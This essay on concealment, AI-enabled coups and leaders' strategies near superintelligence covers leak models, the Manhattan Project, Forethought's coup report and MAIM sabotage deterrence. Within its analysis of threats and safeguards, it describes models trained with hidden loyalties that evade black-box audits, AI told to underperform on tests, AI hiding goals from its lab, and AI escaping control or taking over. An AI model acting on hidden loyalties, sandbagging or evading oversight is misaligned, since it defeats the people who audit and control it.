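| Yearly chance per person (p) | 5,000 people, five years | 50 people, five years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 9% | 0.1% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 60% | 1% |
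| 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 97% | 6% |

Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders revealed:

- **PRISM**, the US National Security Agency's mass collection of internet data, which Edward Snowden exposed after about six years
- **The Tuskegee study**, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for 25 years after penicillin could have cured them
- **The FBI's use of unsound forensic science**, which came out six years after a scientist in its laboratory began to complain

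Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. From that and the number of people involved, he estimated the chance that any one person would expose the secret in a given year. The estimate was about 4 × 10⁻⁶ for both PRISM and Tuskegee, and 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ for the FBI case, about sixty times as high. For his tests he used the lowest figure, which makes secrets easier to keep. Even so, if all 411,000 people working for NASA in 1965 had known that the Moon landings were fake, the chance of exposure would have reached 95% in less than four years.

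The formula treats the probability of at least one leak in a year as the average number of leaks per year, so the leak rate can never exceed one a year. This matters for very large groups, because under the formula even a million people who all talked constantly would have a 37% chance of keeping a secret for a year.

Grimes also made an error in his formula for plots in which the number of conspirators changes over time. In his original graphs, the chance that a plot had come to light fell again as the plotters died. The reader nmrqip pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), a comment on the journal's website, that this is impossible, because an exposed plot can't become secret again. In a *Correction*, Grimes replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk year by year. His formula for a group of constant size was already right, and his main conclusions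 use that one.

### Why critics distrust the estimate of p

The correction left p as uncertain as before. In the same online discussion, another reader, Martin Robbins, objected that three cases can't establish a general value when the estimate from one is more than fifty times the others. Five years later, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) still used the lowest estimate from those cases.

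A deeper problem, raised by the philosopher Hagen (2022) in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, is that Grimes studied only secrets that came out. Suppose ten plots each involve 1,000 people, and after ten years only one has come to light. Applying Grimes's method to that plot alone gives a p nearly seven times as high as the value that fits all ten. Nobody knows how many plots are still hidden, so nobody can properly correct for this.

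Hagen also objects to the headcounts. Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff of 30,000 as knowing about PRISM, which makes p too low if only a few hundred knew. He also counted everyone at NASA as part of the supposed Moon hoax, which makes exposure seem too likely. Because the result depends mostly on N multiplied by p, the two errors cancel out if the same share of staff would know in both cases, but not if a hoax could work with far fewer people. Hagen suggests a few hundred might be enough. With 300 people, the chance of exposure over fifty years is 6% at Grimes's lowest p and 97% at his highest.

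A better argument against a Moon hoax doesn't depend on p. Hagen cites the sociologist Ted Goertzel, who noted that Soviet astronomers tracked the flight. They had every reason to expose a fake. Likewise, American labs with a secret deal would have to fool Chinese developers, investors and jealous competitors as well as their own staff.

The public may also fail to notice a leak. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals for years before a whistleblower got the public's attention. Hagen adds that many plots need secrecy only until they succeed.

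The argument that somebody would have talked is therefore strong only for plans that need many people over many years. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that 5,000 people in the industry share a secret plan, and five years pass without exposure. At Grimes's lowest value of p, that chance should fall only to about 9%. At ten times that value, it should fall to about 4%. A secret slowdown across several labs might well involve thousands of people, because researchers would notice that nobody was using the chips. But if only four chief executives privately agreed to exaggerate the danger, silence would be almost no evidence against such an agreement.

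### What the Manhattan Project hid, and from whom

Large secrets don't always come out. The American project to build the atomic bomb employed about 125,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion, yet most Americans knew nothing about it until the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. For 125,000 people over three years, the formula with Grimes's lowest p gives a 70% chance of exposure. If only 1,000 people knew the project's purpose, the chance falls to about 1%.

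The project's managers limited how many people knew. Workers at the uranium plants watched dials without being told what they were making, and scientists received only the information they needed. The government also had wartime powers that no AI lab has, and it asked newspapers not to mention atomic energy. Small leaks were still common. Army security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching people who weren't supposed to have it, but none of these leaks revealed the full project to the public.

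Officials hid the project from most of Congress too, partly because they feared Congress would cut off its funding. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation into waste in military spending, began asking about one of the project's sites. The secretary of war asked him to stop, and he did. Truman received a full briefing only in April 1945, after he became president.

Stalin knew much more about the American bomb project than Truman did. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on fission and warned Stalin that this probably meant work on a bomb. Scientists had agreed to withhold their papers, which kept their results secret but revealed that they had something to hide. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, then gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb before the Americans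 had tested it. The first Soviet bomb, in 1949, was a close copy, and Fuchs did not confess until 1950.

Grimes's model doesn't distinguish between exposure to the public and exposure to a foreign government. The Manhattan Project stayed secret from voters and legislators, but not from the Soviet Union. The same could happen with AI. A foreign intelligence service can pay, threaten or hack people who would never speak to a journalist, and it can steal an AI model by copying its files.

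### Could a lab hide its strongest system?

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project predicted that a lab that built AGI would, by default, keep it secret for some months while using it to build more powerful systems. He guessed that the public was already learning of frontier abilities about three to nine months after they first existed. A lab's leaders would want secrecy even without an agreement with anyone else, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government shutdown.

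Earlier secret projects in the technology industry failed partly because they needed many employees. Google's staff exposed and protested against Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and Maven, a project to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Kokotajlo expects AGI to need fewer people because the AI would do much of the research. Perhaps a few dozen would be responsible for checking whether it was safe. Grimes's formula supports him. If fifty people knew the secret and each had a 5% chance per year of revealing it, about 200 times Grimes's highest estimate, it would still have a 63% chance of lasting six months.

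Kokotajlo also expects the lab to tell the White House. A president who learned about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already supported it would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor.

He once favoured secrecy because he thought openness would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race anyway and that the Chinese government will find out even if the American public doesn't, so secrecy would mainly keep out researchers who could spot mistakes. His proposals include publishing the scores of a lab's best internal models, giving at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to them, and letting employees criticise the company's safety case in public. He admits that this would give some dangerous people information sooner, and he isn't confident about the details.

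The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic announced Mythos while withholding it from the public, and OpenAI's chief scientist wrote openly about worrying internal results, but Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence. Outsiders can't easily check Kokotajlo's estimate of three to nine months, because only the lab knows when an ability first appeared. Embedded evaluators could check it if the labs gave them the promised access.

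### What each explanation predicts

An observation is evidence of a secret plan only if it would be less likely without one. Rising spending on chips, for example, is weak evidence because it fits almost any account of what the labs are doing. A message in which two chief executives agree to mislead the public would be much stronger evidence, because it would fit only the account in which they have a secret plan.

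Leaks from elites have been common. Thiel gave private lectures in September 2025, and the *Washington Post* had the audio by October. Techdirt reports that three sources told Axios the White House had decided not to publish its framework for testing models, so the decision leaked even though the text stayed secret. Amazon and other companies took complaints about Fable directly to officials, as competitors might be expected to do.

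People have also changed sides or spoken out. When Jacob Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic, he described a race, not a hidden agreement. In an interview with Klein, *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*, Dean Ball, who drafted much of Trump's AI Action Plan, attacked the Pentagon for labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Musk has sued OpenAI, and Anthropic has sued the government. The subscribers who accuse the labs of colluding have so far relied on the labs' public statements.

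In the table, "seen" means that at least one clear example was public by early December 2026. For lawsuits, "not seen" is weak evidence, because the subscribers had not yet obtained the labs' internal messages.

| | Secret plan | Open coordination | Shared interest | Plain rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | Messages that reveal an agreement the parties had denied (not seen) | Details of talks that the parties acknowledge (seen) | Documents in which each party reaches the same view alone (not seen) | Complaints to officials about a competitor (seen) |
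| Lawsuits | Proof of a hidden agreement in internal messages (not seen) | Cases that rely on public statements (seen) | Dismissals because nobody made an agreement (not seen) | Opponents suing one another (seen) |
| Spending | Hidden payments between supposed opponents (not seen) | Joint budgets or agreed cuts (not seen) | Everyone buying more computing (seen) | Money for opposing political campaigns (seen) |
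| Defections | Former insiders who describe the agreement (not seen) | Companies that openly refuse to sign (seen) | Donors who withdraw when giving becomes costly (seen) | Staff who move to a competitor (seen) |

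## How a small group could take power with advanced AI

Seizing a country has always required cooperation from soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. In an AI-enabled coup, a few people seize power illegitimately, using AI to do work that once needed many supporters. The plotters would have fewer people to persuade, and fewer people would know enough that they could expose the plot through leaks, lawsuits or defections.

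### Why rulers have needed other people

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. In a military coup, officers use troops to replace the government. In an executive coup, a head of state takes office legally, then removes the checks on his power one by one. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which went from a fairly healthy democracy to an authoritarian state.

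In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained how military coups work, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that a coup succeeds when soldiers expect it to. Few soldiers want to fight their colleagues, so most side with whoever they think will win. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that the army already supports them. If nobody contradicts them, a tenth of the army can defeat a majority that opposes the coup, because its members don't know that most of their colleagues oppose it too. Soldiers' expectations also protect established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

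Keeping power takes wider cooperation than seizing it. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so much of society was unhappy with how it governed. A leader who attempts an executive coup also has to keep giving his supporters reasons to help him, and officials can resign, leak information or deliberately work slowly.

If AI replaced enough soldiers and officials, a ruler would no longer have to persuade them or fear that they would change sides. Strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work.

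The Forethought report is about AI much more capable than the systems of 2025. Its scenarios require AI that can beat the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and some also require robots that can replace soldiers. Of these abilities, hacking has probably improved most since 2025, as OpenAI's Astra models showed, but armies still consist mainly of people.

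### AI that openly obeys one leader

A head of state could demand that the AI in his army and government obey him personally. This would enable a coup if AI had replaced many soldiers or officials, if the leader could decide whose orders it followed, and if it obeyed even his illegal orders. Generals could try the same within the armed forces, and the chief executive of an AI lab could try it within the company.

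None of this has to be secret. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tensions with a rival power are rising and the army is rushing to buy robots. The president argues that the robots should obey him as commander-in-chief. The army trains them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody settles which takes priority. Davidson thinks a robot army that simply did what the president said would violate the intention of the US constitution. He isn't confident that the text forbids it, since its drafters never considered robots.

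Davidson suggests that machines making up 10% of the army could be enough to take power if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. In civilian government, obedient AI could help a leader use legal powers that governments lack the staff to use fully. For example, the leader could have every opponent investigated for minor offences.

To prevent this, Forethought recommends training military AI to refuse illegal orders and ensuring that no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup. Each officer could control a small group of machines, or several senior officials could have to approve orders to a large group. But commanders may not trust a machine to decide which orders are legal. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for obeying the law. A contract that allows "all lawful purposes", like the one the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic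 in early 2026, also relies on people to notice when a purpose is unlawful.

### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its institution. Lab leaders are best placed to create one because they control how the lab trains its models, but an official, a senior employee or a foreign government might also try.

Someone who wanted to make an AI system secretly loyal to them would have to do it without colleagues noticing, and the system would have to pass every test before an army or government adopted it. In 2025, Forethought considered this very difficult because it required so much technical work. If AI did most of a lab's research, however, the chief executive could give the job to AI systems that already obeyed him. Those systems could make the next generation secretly loyal, and each generation could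 do the same to the one after it, including systems that design military AI. Employees would also lose the kind of power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023 to get Sam Altman reinstated.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that audits that looked only at the models' answers mostly missed secret loyalties in small models, while checks of the training data caught them. This gives some support to Forethought's recommendation that auditors also see a model's training data and inner workings.

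Davidson sees other obstacles for someone trying to make a model secretly loyal to them. A better test invented five years later might reveal the loyalty in a stored copy of the model. A lab's general-purpose model is also unlikely to control weapons directly. Armies would probably use hundreds of specialised systems, and the plotter would need hidden control over enough of them while contractors and security officers checked the designs. A president who openly demands obedience doesn't face these difficulties, which is one reason to worry more about heads of state than about lab leaders.

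Labs can make the plotter's task harder still. They can divide the development of a model among separate teams and have several people review all the code. They can also record a digital fingerprint of the finished model, which would reveal later tampering. Armies can buy from more than one lab. Davidson suggests, for example, that one company's AI might control a robot while another's could shut it down.

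### Exclusive access to powerful AI

Even if no army or government uses disloyal AI, a few people could take power if they had much better AI than everyone else. They could use it to plan a political campaign, find gaps in constitutional law, hack into other people's systems or design weapons. Forethought thinks such a gap could arise because the number of leading labs may shrink and fewer people within each lab may have full access to its AI.

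High computing costs already limit frontier AI to a few companies, and a government might merge those into a single national project. Lab employees can currently use new models months before the public. As the models become more dangerous, labs are likely to restrict access, but a chief executive could demand an exemption to save time, and a president could demand one for national security. If AI replaced the researchers, those leaders would have little reason to give anyone else access. The few who still had access could tell the AI to do badly on tests so that outsiders would underestimate it.

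Anthropic's limited release of Mythos 5 shows why restricting access is hard to judge. It kept a powerful hacking tool away from criminals, but it also gave a private company a large say in who could use it. When an AI ability is too dangerous to release publicly, Forethought recommends giving access to several independent groups, such as auditors, government testers and legislators, and keeping records of all use.

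A company could also gain power over a government without seeking it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes an unintentional seizure of power, in which a government comes to depend on a company's AI for critical operations. This dependence would give the company great influence over the government.

### A fictional lab chief

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, follows a company called OpenBrain. According to a summary in the newsletter *AISN 51 AI Frontiers*, by September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of an AI researcher called Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed. The copies are equivalent to at least 15 million human researchers and make a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. A chief executive with sole control of them would have a larger research staff than any government.

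OpenBrain then discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend, and the story splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain carries on and humans eventually lose control to AI. In the other, it slows down, the government partly nationalises AI development, and the chief executive becomes one of several members of a committee that oversees the AI. AI 2027 presents even that committee as an undesirable concentration of power.

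The chief executive does not become a dictator in either ending. A later story, AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, imagines how he might. One commenter on the story doubted that subtle political manipulation by a loyal AI could raise his odds more than tenfold. If his chance without such an AI were one in a thousand, a tenfold increase would make it one in a hundred. The commenter had little confidence in this estimate, because it is hard to know how far something like a social media algorithm can shift political power.

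### How a small lead could become a large one

Exclusive access is more dangerous if the best AI is far ahead of the rest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers how recursive self-improvement in AI software could produce such a gap. Progress keeps accelerating only if doubling the research effort at least doubles the performance of the software. If one generation of AI produces a successor that performs twice as well, but that successor improves the next generation by only 50%, progress soon slows. The paper gives accelerating progress a roughly even chance.

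A footnote in the paper shows how accelerating growth can widen a lead. Two economies, A and B, grow along the same path, but A is one step ahead. At step t, B's size is e^(t²), where e is about 2.718, and A's is e^((t+1)²), so A is e^(2t+1) times as large as B. If both grew at a constant rate, A's size would be e^(t+1) and B's would be e^t, so A would always be about 2.7 times as large. The table's ratios for steps 1 and 2 come from the paper, and its other values follow from the same formulas.

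| Step | Size of A | Size of B | A divided by B | A divided by B with steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 55 | 2.7 | 20 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 8,100 | 55 | 150 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 8.9 million | 8,100 | 1,100 | 2.7 |

B always stays one step behind A, but the gap in size widens because A grows more in each step than in the last. Similarly, a lab three months behind might be a close rival when progress is steady but much weaker when progress is accelerating.

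The formula is only an illustration, and no real growth can accelerate forever. If A reached a limit, B would reach it one step later and the lead would disappear. B could also catch up sooner by copying or stealing A's methods. To gain a decisive lead, A would have to use its temporary advantage to stop B from catching up. The paper suggests that a leader might buy up scarce materials and sites for power generation, file huge numbers of patents, or influence regulation in its own favour.

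### What could stop a plot

One objection is that other people will have powerful AI too. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and it describes a scenario in which two rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. Better algorithms and open-weight models also give more people access to existing abilities. Davidson agrees that a second strong lab would greatly reduce the risk, because each lab's AI could check the other's for secret loyalties. But rival AI would be much less help against a president whose robots openly obeyed him, because the government would decide which software the robots ran.

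Institutions would also resist a takeover, and for now a lab would be much weaker than the government. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's two best models off the market with a letter. A company in that position would struggle to overthrow the state, but the episode shows how quickly a government can take control of who uses a model. Davidson thinks the risk of an executive coup is greatest in countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, because their leaders have fewer checks to remove.

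*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that showing people would hand power to AI is not enough to show they would lose control permanently, and that one must also explain why they could not take it back. Forethought explains this well for a coup by robot soldiers, since a court could not enforce its ruling against them. Its case is weaker for political strategy and persuasion because, as it admits, nobody knows how large an advantage AI would have over people in these areas.

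A plotter might also lose power to the AI. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, argued that a lab able to train an AI to hide its loyalties should worry that the AI is also hiding goals from the lab. The head of a lab already has a comfortable life, so even a one-in-twenty chance of helping AI take over might deter him. Davidson replied that the lab could teach the AI to pass outsiders' tests but keep the lab's own, better tests secret from the AI, so the lab would still have reason to trust it. He also expects labs to deploy AI widely despite some risk of misalignment, in which case a plot might add little to the danger.

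But he conceded that a plotter would probably have to get the army to adopt the lab's AI faster than he otherwise would, before rivals supplied much of the army's AI. A leader who feared misalignment might therefore hesitate. But if he wrongly trusted a misaligned system, his coup could succeed and the AI could then take power from him. Research that makes AI reliably follow instructions would reduce that danger, but it would also make AI more useful to a plotter.

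### How experts rate the danger

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk within their expertise, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

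The experts rated the severity of power centralisation at 3.47 out of 5 on average, almost the same as the three highest-rated risks, at 3.49 each. They gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments took no new measures, and 11% if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective ones. Of all the experts, 23.5% named it among the three risks that concerned them most, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

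The 18% estimate covers more than the chance of a coup. Its category also includes AI making wealth more unequal, and a large enough financial loss could count as catastrophic without anyone seizing power. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their experts were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. The experts disagreed widely about this risk too, since there are no past cases to show how often it occurs.

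Estimates of the chance of a coup are little more than guesses. Davidson gave a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States and called the number "very made up". He explained it as two steps with a 40% chance each, which would give 16%, and added that the total should perhaps be higher because either a lab or the government could attempt a coup. Members of the AI Futures Project gave a chance of between 2% and 20% that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming AI itself does not take over.

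Advanced AI could give a few people the capacity to seize power, and some of them might be tempted, but none of this is evidence that any lab leader, politician or officer intends to do so. As a sign of the temptation, Davidson says that Elon Musk altered the instructions of his lab's chatbot, Grok, to promote political views he liked. That is much less extreme than overthrowing a government, and Davidson thinks an executive who merely wanted more influence might be unwilling to build a secret loyalty into an AI.

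### Safeguards and what they cost

Forethought wants safeguards before AI can meaningfully help a coup. Besides the measures against each kind of plot, it recommends that labs disclose their internal models' capabilities and how they use their computing power. Whistleblowers should have legal protection, and the AI should alert independent people if someone asks it to help with a coup. Security has to protect against a lab's own senior executives as well as outsiders. The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 could check some of this, but only with the full access that the labs have so far withheld.

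Sharing a powerful model more widely makes a coup harder but gives criminals and foreign spies more chances to obtain it. Forethought therefore recommends making help with strategy widely available, giving hacking tools first to those who protect critical systems, and having several government bodies oversee military research. It also advises against merging the labs into one national project unless other risks make this necessary. A single project might reduce racing and improve security, but there would be no comparable lab to check its models. Davidson thinks a very carefully designed project could still be safer than the weak controls of 2025, and that several well-regulated labs would be safer than either.

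AI that always obeyed the law could also cause problems. Filan pointed out that the United States exists because people broke British law. If a state tried to secede illegally but with broad public support, an automated army would have to take a side, and the people who trained it would have influenced that choice years earlier. Davidson agreed that strict obedience might make today's arrangements too hard to change. He suggested that in unclear cases AI could follow the ruling it would expect from reasonable supreme court judges acting in good faith.

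A powerful leader might remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that some would be difficult for one person to remove, such as the terms of a contract between a government and a lab. The others would still help, because many people who might seize power would do so only if they had an easy opportunity. Forethought also argues that even powerful people should want strong safeguards, because someone else might seize power instead. Some founders of AI labs have feared that their rivals would do this. But the argument is most persuasive while nobody knows who will be ahead. A leader who has a large lead and expects to keep it has much less reason to accept limits on his own power.

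## What leaders might do as superintelligence approaches

Few leaders can expect a large lead that lasts. A leader who believes superintelligence is near and rivals are close behind can try to build it first, stop others from building it, share it with them, let it make the decisions, or hide somewhere safe. People with real influence over AI have considered all five.

### Racing so that a worse actor does not win

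In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought "almost definitely not", and that if so, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The message appears in *OpenAI email archives*, a collection drawn mostly from exhibits in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

Elon Musk feared what Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might do with advanced AI. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

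By September 2017 two of Musk's co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, had a similar fear about him. OpenAI needed billions of dollars for compute, and the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company to raise the money. Musk wanted to be chief executive and wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control", although he expected this to change quickly and proposed a board on which he would have about a quarter of the influence. Sutskever and Brockman answered that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build a company in which he could become the dictator if he chose to. They also disagreed with Musk's claim that their ability to leave was their greatest power, because once the company was on track to AGI, the company would matter more than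 any individual. They told Altman, too, that they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive so much.

Musk called the email "the final straw". He left OpenAI in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. OpenAI (2024) published these messages while Musk was suing it, so it had reason to choose messages that made him look bad. But the September email is also a court exhibit, and ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes the same passage.

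The emails are good evidence that some founders feared a dictatorship in private as well as in public. They also show a weakness in racing to keep a worse actor from winning. Everyone agreed that no one person should control AGI, but they disagreed about who was the danger. Fear of DeepMind led people to found OpenAI, and distrust within OpenAI led people to found Anthropic and xAI. Each new lab added a competitor to the race, which in most race models makes a disaster more likely.

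### Whether the winner could keep the prize

Reaching superintelligence first matters much less if a rival soon catches up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". He argued that the first project's chance of getting one depends on how its lead compares with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If a rival is six months behind and the transition takes five years, both projects will be in transition for most of that time, but if it takes two weeks, the leader will finish before the rival starts.

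A leader with such an advantage might not use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. Bostrom thought human leaders often hold back because they are unsure they would succeed, dislike large gambles or cannot rely on their own side to cooperate. He expected a superintelligence to have fewer of these difficulties.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of the race to AGI would get a decisive lead. An AI at capability level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. Winning a war also takes large numbers of weapons, which better software can't produce quickly. A country that is falling behind could attack the leader's data centres or steal its model. Experts generally rate the labs' security at two or three on a five-level scale, and only level five keeps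 out the most capable states. Rapid self-improvement is the most likely source of a huge lead, but it also makes the AI more likely to escape control, in which case no country would have the lead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, but the payoffs they use to illustrate this support restraint only if it makes the rival less likely to race. Both countries get 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A country that cannot influence its rival therefore never does worse by racing, and it does better if the rival races too. If the rival would race with 90% probability against a country that was racing, restraint is the better choice only if it brings that probability below 60%. They warn against putting weight on the exact numbers, and they do think restraint would have a large effect, because a country that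 races convinces others that they must race too.

Racing is still American policy. President Trump has said his priority is the lead over China, according to Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026). Support for racing has weakened inside the labs. The same article quotes Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on long-term strategy, asking whether he should envy another country for being faster to build machines that it can't control either. His colleague Jakub Pachocki wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once a person understands the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Racing makes sense for a leader who is sure that a much worse rival will build superintelligence regardless, and that he can control his own. Ball and Pachocki mainly doubt that he can control it.

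### Deterring and sabotaging rivals

A state that fears losing the race could try to make sure that nobody finishes it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worked this out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works like this:

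1. States spy on one another's AI projects, looking for any that could bring a decisive lead or escape control.
2. A state that finds one sabotages it covertly, for example by corrupting a training run.
3. If that fails, it attacks the project's data centres or power supply openly, first by hacking and as a last resort with missiles.
4. Every state expects the others to do this, so none of them makes a bid for dominance.

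Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, because afterwards it may be too late, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI powers are already in this position, since data centres are easy to damage. To keep the peace, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection. They prefer this to a voluntary moratorium, which nobody could verify, and to a secret American project to build superintelligence first, which China would probably notice and attack.

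If success is worth a lot, the threat of sabotage deters a government only when sabotage is very likely to work. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government would gain 10 from a successful bid and lose 1 from a sabotaged one. Sabotage would then have to work at least about 91% of the time to deter it. Rivals who detect 95% of such projects and stop 95% of those they detect would stop about 90%, which is not quite enough. The risk of escalation makes the threat more effective. If a failed bid might also start a war, raising the loss from failure to 10, a 50% chance of sabotage is enough.

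Detection may be the hardest part. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show what it is training or reveal a better algorithm. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this difficulty is larger than the plan's inventors admit. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that nobody has drawn a clear line between acceptable research and a bid for dominance, and doubts that sabotage could stop progress for long. Past sabotage supports that doubt. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts believe the United States and Israel built, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them.

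Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry most about escalation. If labs become good at resisting hackers, perhaps with AI that repairs its own flaws, governments could stop them only with missiles. A government might then bomb the wrong data centre because it misread the work inside. Deterrence also restrains the two sides only if both believe in it, so one leader who doesn't take superintelligence seriously could provoke an attack unintentionally. They still think deterrence deserves study as a way to buy time.

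In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) repeated to their critics that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance. MIRI agrees on this point. If they are right, states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and the useful work is to prevent mistakes. No government has publicly announced a policy of threatening sabotage. American controls on chip exports are a much milder way of holding a rival back. The ability to sabotage has clearly grown, since OpenAI's Astra models can now break into well-protected networks, but defenders can use such models too.

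### Sharing control or benefits

Two rivals who would otherwise race can both gain by building superintelligence together, or by agreeing to divide what it produces. In another example with invented figures, a safe superintelligence is worth 100 to whoever controls it, a race has a 30% chance of ending in disaster, and a joint project has a 10% chance. The leader would win the race 80% of the time, so it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 56 from racing, and the follower can expect 14. The joint project has an expected value of 90. Any split that gives the leader between about 62% and 84% of that value leaves both better off.

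The follower, however, has to believe that it will get its share. No one could enforce a promised share of future profits once the other side controlled a superintelligence, just as Acemoglu and Robinson's rulers could not rely on being compensated. The follower would be safer with some control from the start, for example if neither side could run the system without the other's approval.

Rivals have worked together on expensive science projects before. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev backed a joint fusion reactor, now called ITER, which the United States, Russia, China, the European Union and others are still building in France. But nobody expected a fusion reactor to give any country control of the world, so the partners risked little by sharing the design and were willing to wait decades.

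A joint project also needs someone to run it. In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation own OpenAI's technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and Altman. Such a project would share the benefits widely but leave the power with a very small group. A joint project between governments would have the same problem if only two presidents controlled it.

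OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. But OpenAI would judge whether a rival qualified, so it could easily avoid keeping the promise. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the lab employees' petition of July 2026 asked Washington to back an international framework able to slow development. In November, Altman and Brockman proposed common limits on how capable models may become. A government would give up much less by accepting either proposal than by putting its best lab under joint ownership.

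### Letting AI make the decisions

Keeping people in charge has a downside if an AI makes better decisions than they do. Supporters of handing decisions to AI usually point to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less or not at all once the cars are clearly safer. The argument is good where people agree on the goal, can measure the results and can take the decision back. Driving meets all three conditions, but dividing a country's wealth fails at least the first because people disagree about what is fair.

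The idea became the subject of a public quarrel in November 2026. On November 22, Wang wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman had said earlier that month, "I want people to have the agency over the future." The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that he also said a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if people had to give up all control over the future to get it.

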